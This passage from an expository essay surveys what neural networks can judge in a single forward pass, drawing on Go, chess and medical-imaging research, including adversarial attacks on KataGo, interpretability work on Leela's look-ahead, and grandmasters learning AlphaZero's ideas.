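*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, describes the stages of this process. After three hours of training, the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of keeping groups alive and surrounding territory. Along the way it discovered some of the standard corner sequences that people use, and it later dropped at least one of them for its own variation.

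AlphaGo Zero played about 29 million games against itself in 40 days. At around 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that is some nine trillion simulations. A person looking at one position per second would need about 300,000 years to get through them. A pass through the trained network takes as many steps as it did on the first day, because the network is no deeper. Training has stored the results of all those simulations in the weights, where one short pass can use them.

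AlphaGo Zero is a partial answer to the objection that a network trained on human writing has no obvious reason to surpass the writers, since it had no human games to copy. But it had a perfect simulator of the rules and an undisputed winner at the end of each game, and neither exists for a three-year research plan.

### The network alone, and the network with search

The *Nature* paper rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead has about a 75% chance of winning. It rated AlphaGo Zero's network without any search at 3,055. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) repeats this figure.

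| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The ratings in the first two rows are close. AlphaGo Fan searched with 176 graphics processors and beat a professional in every game of their match. Based on the ratings, a network that picks its moves without search should score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, but only about 2% against AlphaGo Lee.

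Search adds 2,130 Elo points to the same network's rating. The network has learned a great deal from its searches, but each improvement to the network also improves the search, so the network still plays better with search than without it.

### Is one pass superhuman at Go?

The best-documented estimate of a network's strength against people is for KataGo, a free program that trains in much the same way and that many professionals study with. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of its leading 2022 network without search in two ways.

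The first evidence comes from KGS, a website where people and programs play Go. Three accounts there ran a slightly older KataGo network without search and ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th. People ranked near them held places between 6th and 78th in Europe. This is a rough guide to the network's strength, since people take online games less seriously than tournaments, some may secretly use a program, and a person can play the same bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses.

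The second method was a chain of comparisons between programs. It started with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals while using a very large search. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which put it about 400 points above the top human rating of 3,845. They added 150 points for a later version of ELF, bringing the total to 4,395, and assumed that an early KataGo network was about as strong. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against that early network with a search of 1,600 steps, so it was about 823 points weaker. A much larger search would have given the early network another 834 points. Subtracting both differences from 4,395 leaves about 2,738, which Wang and colleagues call the level of a weak professional.

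At that rating, KataGo without search would beat the world's best player in roughly one game out of 600. The main text of the same paper describes it as "competitive with top professionals", but these calculations do not support that. The calculations have a wide margin of error, because the 90% figure is an assumption and ELF may have been stronger or weaker than that. They also depend on ratings adding up across very different opponents, and the attacks in the rest of the paper show that this can fail badly. AlphaGo Zero's 3,055 is a useful cross-check, though on a slightly different scale. On the scale for human professionals, a rating like that would belong to someone in the world's top 500.

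KataGo's training site has offered newer networks since then. Wang and colleagues thought the larger networks already in training might gain up to 150 points, but the gap to the best human was about 1,100 points. Tseng, McLean and colleagues estimated in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that a network from December 2023 passes the best human rating on record when it searches 64 positions per move.

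By these estimates, the network using a single pass plays Go better than nearly everyone who has learned the game but worse than the best professionals, so a single pass is not superhuman. With a search that uses a few dozen passes, the network can beat anyone.

The comparison puts the network at a disadvantage, though, because professionals earn their ratings in games where they have time to read out long sequences, while the network has one pass. If a professional had to place each stone after a fraction of a second, the network might well win. Its immediate judgment may be better than any person's, but a strong professional with time to think can usually find a better move. KataGo's single-step judgments therefore reach only the first of the three grades of irreproducibility, because people can match them but not at the same speed.

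### What chose move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol is the most famous move in computer Go and is often cited as an example of machine intuition. It astonished the commentators, and Google reported after the match that it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. In the retrospective *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still presents it as "a single creative play".

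The 1 in 10,000 figure came from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned to predict human moves. If AlphaGo had relied on that network alone, it would almost certainly have played a different move. The policy network only suggested which moves to explore. AlphaGo then searched through possible continuations, using a separate value network to estimate who would win from the positions it reached, and the search settled on move 37. DeepMind's summary of the system obscures the role of the search by saying that the policy network "selects the next move to play".

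With the toy numbers from the corner and centre example, the search would first try a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 after about a million simulations, or sooner if the favoured moves began to look worse. AlphaGo's actual settings were different, but the example shows how many simulations a search may need to override the network's initial judgment.

Lee's best move, the 78th of the fourth game, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, by Google's figures, and he went on to win. Aja Huang of the DeepMind team later explained that the policy network had failed to guide the program to the right continuation. AlphaGo's search had found its own brilliant and unlikely move in the other game, but it missed Lee's.

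Move 37 involved single-step judgment but is not a clean case of it, because the move also depended on search. The value network made each of its estimates in one pass. A printout of the whole search would contain thousands of lines of ordinary Go notation, each with a number attached. A Go player could follow every line and still be unable to work out why the network rated one final position 0.55 and another 0.48. The search resembles a chain of thought in which people can read each step but cannot reproduce the judgments that decide the outcome.

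If the search found a move like move 37 during AlphaGo Zero's training, the simulations that favoured it would become a training target for the network. After enough similar games, the network would suggest such a move without searching. The finished network's apparent intuition may therefore have come from long calculations during training.

### Blunders that an amateur can see

A program that plays well on average can still play badly in some positions. Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. During training, it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see the network's weights. In games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

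The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules that computer programs use. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

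They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. KataGo could save the group with a few simple moves but does not make them. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

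The ring attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97% of games against the unpatched program searching 4,096 positions a move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. At ten million positions a move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Searching further helped somewhat, but the same network evaluates the position at the end of each line of the search, and it evaluates the ring wrongly.

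The attacker is a poor player that loses to human amateurs, so its wins do not show that it is better at Go. People can also copy what it does. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied records of its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

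In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again. Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and the attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program built on a transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board.

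| Program under attack | Method of attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, repaired | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, repaired | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, repaired | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
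| KataGo, May 2024, repaired further | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program built on a transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

In the two-stone gift, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot take the attacker's stone in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

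The defences always worked against attacks the program had already faced, but none held against every new attacker. They did increase the computing power needed for new attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took about 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. One new attacker beat the resulting program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions a move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096.

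Tseng and colleagues note that the various rings look much alike to people, and that a player who knows how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all. KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately, whereas the novice chick sexers could apply one sheet of instructions to many different birds. A human beginner can also learn about the ring from one sentence of advice, but KataGo's network could not learn about it even from many examples. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. Go gives perfect feedback, but only on the games the program plays, so if neither side ever threatens a ring, training gives neither side a reason to learn how to defend one.

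KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Someone judging KataGo by its results in ordinary games would not have noticed them. Yet in the positions where it fails, an amateur can see that a group is in danger while the program forecasts a near-certain win. People may therefore be able to catch some of a system's worst errors even if they cannot reproduce its best judgments, at least when the error is visible on the board.

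### How professionals study with the programs

In December 2017, DeepMind released a teaching tool that lets players study AlphaGo's judgments of 6,000 openings from 230,000 human games. For each opening, the tool shows the chance of winning that AlphaGo Master estimated from ten million simulations. Ke Jie had already concluded from AlphaGo's games that, after thousands of years of human effort, people were still completely wrong about how to play.

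Players can see from these percentages which openings the program rates highest, but not why. A professional can memorise a good reply without understanding why it works, so better opening play alone would not show that the professional's judgment had improved in unfamiliar positions.

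## Chess: playing at grandmaster strength in one pass

AlphaZero learned chess with the same training loop as Go, but a network can also learn by copying a program that searches well. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to copy Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time, which examines huge numbers of continuations before each move. Their experiment shows how much of that search a network can replace with a single pass through 16 layers.

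### Copying a search engine

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess. They had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position, and turned each evaluation into a percentage chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 24 years to run one after another.

They then trained transformers to predict the percentages. The network receives a position and one possible move. It divides the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 equal ranges and gives a probability for each. The program averages these into a single number:

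Q(s, a) = Σ z × P(z | s, a)

Here s is the position, a is the move, z is the winning chance that a range stands for, and P is the probability the network gives that range. If the network gives a 50% probability to each of two winning chances, 60% and 70%, Q is 65%. The program calculates Q for every legal move, usually about 30 of them, and plays the move with the highest Q.

Choosing a move therefore takes about 30 passes. None depends on the result of another, so the serial depth is barely greater than that of one pass.

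Ruoss and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which the network names its move in a single pass. Among small networks that learned from the same games, this version solved 66% of a set of chess puzzles, while the version that rates every move solved 83%. The researchers suspect that the stricter version did worse mainly because it learned only which move Stockfish rated best and nothing about the other moves.

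The largest network, with 270 million weights, solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. Just 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so memorisation cannot explain the score.

Adding layers helped only up to a point. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers but kept the number of weights the same, networks with two or four layers solved about half the puzzles or fewer. The share solved was 79.5% with eight layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

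The network's skill also depends on familiar arrangements of pieces. In Fischer random chess, which starts with the back-row pieces shuffled, the smallest network had a Lichess rating of 1,539, compared with 2,054 in ordinary chess. The two ratings come from separate pools of games, but the gap is very large. Similarly, the memory advantage of Chase and Simon's chess master disappeared when they scattered the pieces at random.

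### How strong is a network without search?

In 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, the largest network earned a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs, the same network was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to go wrong. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more severely than people do. Strong players who reviewed the network's games found that when it lost to a program, the cause was usually a single blunder.

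The network also had some help from Stockfish. When every good move has a winning chance near 100%, the network's scores don't distinguish a quick win from a slow one, and it sometimes played aimlessly until it had lost the win. So when its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program played the one that Stockfish rated highest. The rating of 2,895 therefore depends partly on Stockfish, although the network had to reach those winning positions by itself.

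Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a free engine built on AlphaZero's method.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | One pass | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero's value network | One pass per legal move | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| Leela's policy network | One pass | 2,292 | 88.6% |
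| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | One pass per legal move | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's value network | One pass per legal move | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | Search with 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Search, 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | Search with 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish | Search, 1.5 seconds per position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

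The largest network is rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish it was trained to copy, so it should score about 9% in games against that version. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a bigger network would close the gap. They also think a network that learns by copying is unlikely to become much better than the program it copies.

Leela's networks learn from self-play, so they have no such ceiling. Its policy network is as strong as the largest copying network and needs only one pass per move. Search still adds 566 points, so the policy network alone should score only about 4% against the full engine.

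It is harder to tell whether a network without search could beat the best people, because its rating depends heavily on its opponents. Ruoss and colleagues measured a Lichess rating of 2,224 for Leela's policy network, almost entirely against programs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the same network a rating above 2,600. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 2,306 in bullet games, which last a minute or two per player, 2,099 in blitz and 2,237 in the somewhat longer rapid games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Leela network, BT4, won all five of its games against a player rated above 2,100, who is strong but far below grandmaster level.

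A website rating is weaker evidence than a match against the world's top players, and the result of such a match would depend heavily on the time limit. The largest copying network takes about 57 milliseconds to choose a move and gains nothing from a longer game, while people choose better moves when they have time to think. The rating of 2,895 is therefore good evidence of grandmaster strength in blitz, but little evidence of strength in games that last for hours.

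### Two positions that Stockfish misjudged

A network can be weaker than Stockfish overall but better at one kind of judgment. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained CF-240M, a 15-layer network, on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself. CF-240M has a rating of 2,347 when it chooses each move in one pass, on a scale tied to the 2,299 rating in the table.

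One of their examples is a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side cannot break through however long it tries. In a tournament for chess programs, Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still estimated its advantage at seven pawns. Its estimate stayed above three pawns for more than 100 further moves, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, but the game was a draw. When Monroe and Chalmers gave CF-240M a position from this game, it put 92.8% of its probability on the only move that draws and estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3%, all in one pass.

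In the other example, from a different game between the two engines, Leela, playing Black, trapped White's rook by advancing a pawn. Stockfish did not evaluate its position as worse until several moves later, although it was searching hundreds of millions of positions. CF-240M gives the pawn move a probability of 37%, the highest of any move, and puts Black's winning chance at 40%.

Monroe and Chalmers then removed the white pawn that blocked the rook's escape. This put Black another pawn ahead, but the trap no longer worked. The network's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell to 17%, and the probability of the pawn move fell to under 5%. Its judgment therefore depended on whether the rook could escape rather than on a count of the pieces.

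Leela was searching when it played these two games, so only CF-240M's percentages show what a single pass can do. Monroe and Chalmers also chose the positions because they were striking. Still, a single pass correctly judged positions that an enormous search got wrong.

Monroe and Chalmers call this understanding humanlike. Experienced players know about fortresses and trapped pieces, and once someone points to the rook, they can check that it has no way out. CF-240M also finds each move of a famous attack in which the grandmaster Nigel Short marched his king across the board, moves that Short had already found himself. In these cases, CF-240M in one pass is better than a powerful engine at judgments that people can also make and check.

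### Looking ahead inside the pass

None of this shows how a network reaches its judgment. It might match the position to thousands of remembered patterns or work out what happens next. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of the second in Leela's 15-layer policy network.

The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each square and updates all the lists at every layer. Information about a move tends to be in the lists for the squares involved in it, so researchers know where to look for it.

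In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, the numbers on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough for them. They kept the ones the main network solved, about 22,500. They then ran three experiments:

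1. They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the probability of the correct move fell, that square held information the network needed.
2. They switched off individual attention weights, the numbers that control how much information one square takes from another.
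3. They trained a probe, a small separate calculation that tries to read something from a network's internal numbers. Its task was to predict where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply.

They measured the effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In the first experiment, replacing the numbers for the later move's landing square (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square and the first move's landing square, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

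The second experiment found that a single attention weight in layer 12 often carries the information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting only this weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other attention weights match the ways that knights, bishops or rooks move, and the network seems to use them to work out what a piece could do after a later move.

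The probe identified the correct landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play and that its look-ahead behavior varies greatly between positions.

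These are difficult tactical puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. But in some positions, its "intuition" evidently involves more than recognition. A single pass contains a short calculation, in which successive layers compute successive steps and different possibilities are computed in parallel. This is consistent with Roger's estimate of about one serial step per layer. Fifteen layers are enough for a few moves of look-ahead, if the network has learned in training to use them that way.

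### Tracing a missed checkmate

BT4 also has 15 layers. Lin and colleagues tested how far ahead it can find a forced checkmate without search. It solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, 97.0% of mate-in-two, 89.0% of mate-in-three, 77.6% of mate-in-four and 70.7% of mate-in-five. This decline is what one would expect if the number of layers limits how far ahead the network can look, although longer puzzles are also harder in other ways.

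To trace the calculation, Lin and colleagues approximated each part of the network with thousands of simpler components called features, only 30 of which are active on a square at once. Many features have a meaning that a chess player can check, such as one that is active on squares an enemy rook protects along its row. Researchers can switch a feature off, or copy it to another square, and see how the move probabilities change.

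In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture. The checkmate works because White's bishop supports the queen on h7 and Black's rook does not protect that square. Lin and colleagues found features that carried information about the bishop to h7. When they cut this connection, the probability of the checkmate fell to 23.4%. When they copied the signal for "an enemy rook protects this square" onto h7, it fell to 9.3%. The probability BT4 gave to the checkmate therefore depended on the same two facts that a person would mention.

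Lin and colleagues concluded that BT4 underrated the checkmate because White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in it, made the network give too much weight to defence. BT4 gives the checkmate 91.7% when the pawn is removed from the board, and 90.6% when the pawn stays but the feature that registers it is switched off.

Researchers found this by intervening in the network's calculation. Nobody could have learned it from the move itself, or from the network's own explanation if it could give one. The researchers also found that the network's top two moves in a position depend on mostly different features. The features that mattered most for each move overlapped by 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network was confident. BT4 therefore seems to assess possible moves largely in parallel.

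The approximations lose some of what the original network computes, Lin and colleagues could not interpret every feature, and the full explanation covers only one position. But researchers can trace part of a single pass, and the explanation is sometimes short enough for a chess player to follow.

### Right answers that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same 15-layer network as Jenner and colleagues, and looked at which move it would choose if it stopped early. They skipped the remaining layers and used the usual final step to turn the internal numbers into move probabilities. In a tournament between these cut-off versions, most of the playing strength appeared only near the end of the pass. The rating was 993 after six layers, 1,082 after eleven, 1,670 after fourteen and 2,268 after all fifteen.

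Yet the last layers sometimes make the answer worse. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. For comparison, the full network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same conditions. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves giving up material, and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution.

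The earlier layers do not seem to have solved these puzzles by luck. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on them, they found much the same signs of calculation as in the puzzles the network got right. They traced the mistakes to a preference for safe moves that grows towards the end of the pass. By adjusting the next-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, they recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000, the adjusted network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before, so the preference for safety is often right.

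In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's other output, its value estimate, was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. Someone checking the network could have caught most of these errors by comparing its two outputs, without understanding the position. In a language model, a similar check might compare the line "approach B looks more promising" with the model's separate estimates of how each approach would turn out. That check would catch errors only where the two disagree, so it could miss an error in the weights that affected both.

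### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can explain a move most easily when the network's reasons match ideas chess players already have. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) found many strong matches between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that lacked such a match, and tested whether some of the world's best players could learn them.

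They represented an idea as a list of numbers v, which gives a weight to each of the numbers z inside AlphaZero's network. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line it had rejected. They then looked for the simplest v that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

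z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal numbers after t steps of the preferred and rejected lines. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

This procedure produces many candidate ideas, most of them familiar or useless. Schut and colleagues focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They kept an idea only if an earlier version of the network could learn it from examples, and if patterns in AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns in human games did. The test with the earlier version removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest.

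*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint of the study, names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four ideas, with four puzzles for each idea. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody gave them a name or description of any idea. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

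| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported improvement of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Using 7 of 16, the four together went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

One idea was to provoke a small weakness before carrying out a plan. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster made the natural move of bringing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop to a different square to tempt a pawn forward, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour matters in one continuation, where White later gives up the queen. The sacrifice works only if the pawn has moved; otherwise White is lost. The grandmaster solved none of the first four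 puzzles on this idea, and two of four new ones after studying it.

The teaching did not seem to work for another idea, which involved accepting a loss of material in return for more space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one because the opponent could try to hold on to the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that the idea may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

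Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but given these counts, it should be at least 0.3 if each idea is treated as one observation. The improvement is still unlikely to be chance, but it is much less certain than it would be with the published standard error.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied equally difficult puzzles on unrelated ideas. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the four grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. They think this affects top players less because such players always look for surprising moves. But a player who has just seen a series of puzzles in which AlphaZero didn't play the natural move has good reason to distrust the natural move in the next one.

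The experiment also doesn't isolate single-step judgment. The ideas came from the network's internal numbers, but search selected the lines used to find them and supplied the correct answers. The grandmasters also studied lines from the search, so they could see what each move led to. An overseer who reads only "approach B looks more promising" has no such lines to study.

Before studying worked examples, some of the world's strongest players missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves, even though they could analyse each position in depth. Their time was limited, so this result doesn't meet the second grade of irreproducibility, in which people fail even with unlimited time. After studying the examples, they still missed more than half. But four examples are very little training in an idea that AlphaZero developed over millions of games, so the grandmasters might have learned much more with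 longer training.

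## Images: sex from the retina and place from a photograph

In Go, a strong professional with time to think can still beat a network limited to one forward pass per move. With some medical images, extra time does not seem to help people. An eye doctor can study a photograph for as long as she likes and not see something that a network detects in a single pass.

### Sex from the back of the eye

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina, the blood vessels that branch across it, and the optic disc, a bright circle where the nerve to the brain leaves the eye. Doctors use these photographs to look for disease. They knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from one.

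In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on about 1.78 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict sex, age, blood pressure and other facts about them. They averaged the answers of ten networks, which can run side by side, so the serial depth is still about that of one pass. They tested the networks on 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank, a British research project, and 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service.

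The networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 in both groups. The AUC is the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen man's eye as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman's eye. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

Predictions of some other traits from the same photographs were much less accurate. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the predictions accounted for only 13% of the variation in body mass index.

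Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* soon reported a replication. Clinicians without programming skills trained a network on 84,743 photographs, and it reached an AUC of 0.93. On 252 photographs from a different clinic, it was right 78.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 85.4% on healthy eyes and 69.4% on eyes with disease in the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision, so the fovea may hold some of the information about sex.

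Poplin and colleagues also made heat maps showing which areas of the image mattered most to each prediction. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc. But a heat map only shows where the information might be, so a doctor who examines the optic disc still doesn't know what to look for. The maps also came from smaller, weaker networks that the researchers had trained separately, and the networks that scored 0.97 may have relied on different areas.

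### Teaching people to see it

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what the differences are. They trained their own network on 3,306 photographs, then altered some photographs step by step until the network rated them as strongly male or strongly female. In the "male" versions, thick tubes like blood vessels appeared and the optic disc stood out more. From these pictures and from heat maps, the researchers wrote down 14 guesses about differences that they could measure. Nine of the 14 held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. On average, men's eyes have:

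- a greater total length of blood vessels
- more points where vessels branch
- more branches
- more vessels in the upper part of the retina on the side nearest the temple
- a darker ring around the optic disc.

They then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had no experience with such images. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and picked the male eye, with no time limit. Participants then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs, each followed by the right answer. After training, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback. Because the task was to pick the male eye from a pair, the results can be compared with the networks' AUCs, although the photographs were not all the same.

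| Who judged | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 51.6% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 65.9% |
| Non-experts before training | 52.0% |
| Non-experts after training | 66.2% |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 66% or 73%, depending on the source of the photographs |
| Poplin and colleagues' networks | 97% |

The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage, either before or after the training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, where novices also learned quickly once someone told them what to look for. After the training, the participants did roughly as well as the network that supplied the hints. But that network was far weaker than Poplin's, and the training closed only about a third of the gap between guessing and 97%.

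The five differences are simply too small to close the rest. Men's eyes had 349 branching points on average and women's had 333, but the number varies so much from person to person (a standard deviation of about 56) that the two averages are only 0.3 standard deviations apart. If d is that distance, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, then

share of pairs correct = Φ(d / √2)

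With d = 0.3, someone who always picked the eye with more branching points would be right in about 58% of pairs. If all five differences were independent, their combined d would be about 0.55, which gives 65%. The true figure is probably lower, because several of the differences describe the same vessels and so are not independent. On this rough estimate, people learned about as much as they could from the five differences.

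A score of 97% needs a d of about 2.7. That would take around 80 independent differences as strong as the branching points, like the many faint cues in a mammogram, or a few much stronger ones that nobody has described, like the bead on the chick. Ipek Oruc, who led the research, takes the remaining gap as a sign that there are more differences to discover, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*. Yamashita and colleagues had earlier reached 77.9% accuracy by combining many measured features of the eye, as Delavari and colleagues discuss. So there are probably more differences for people to find, though a person could hardly measure dozens of features by eye.

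This is good evidence for the second grade of irreproducibility, because the ophthalmologists could look for as long as they wanted and did no better than chance. But they had never had a reason to look for sex in a retina, and someone who spent years on the problem might find something. The evidence doesn't reach the third grade, because the training lasted only 15 minutes and nobody has reported what doctors could do after months of practice with feedback. The network's answer is easy to check, since the patient's sex is on file.

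### Race from X-rays

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks that predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Black patients in three large collections. The networks also worked on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of their training data. The researchers then tested the obvious explanations one at a time.

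| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Different rates of disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
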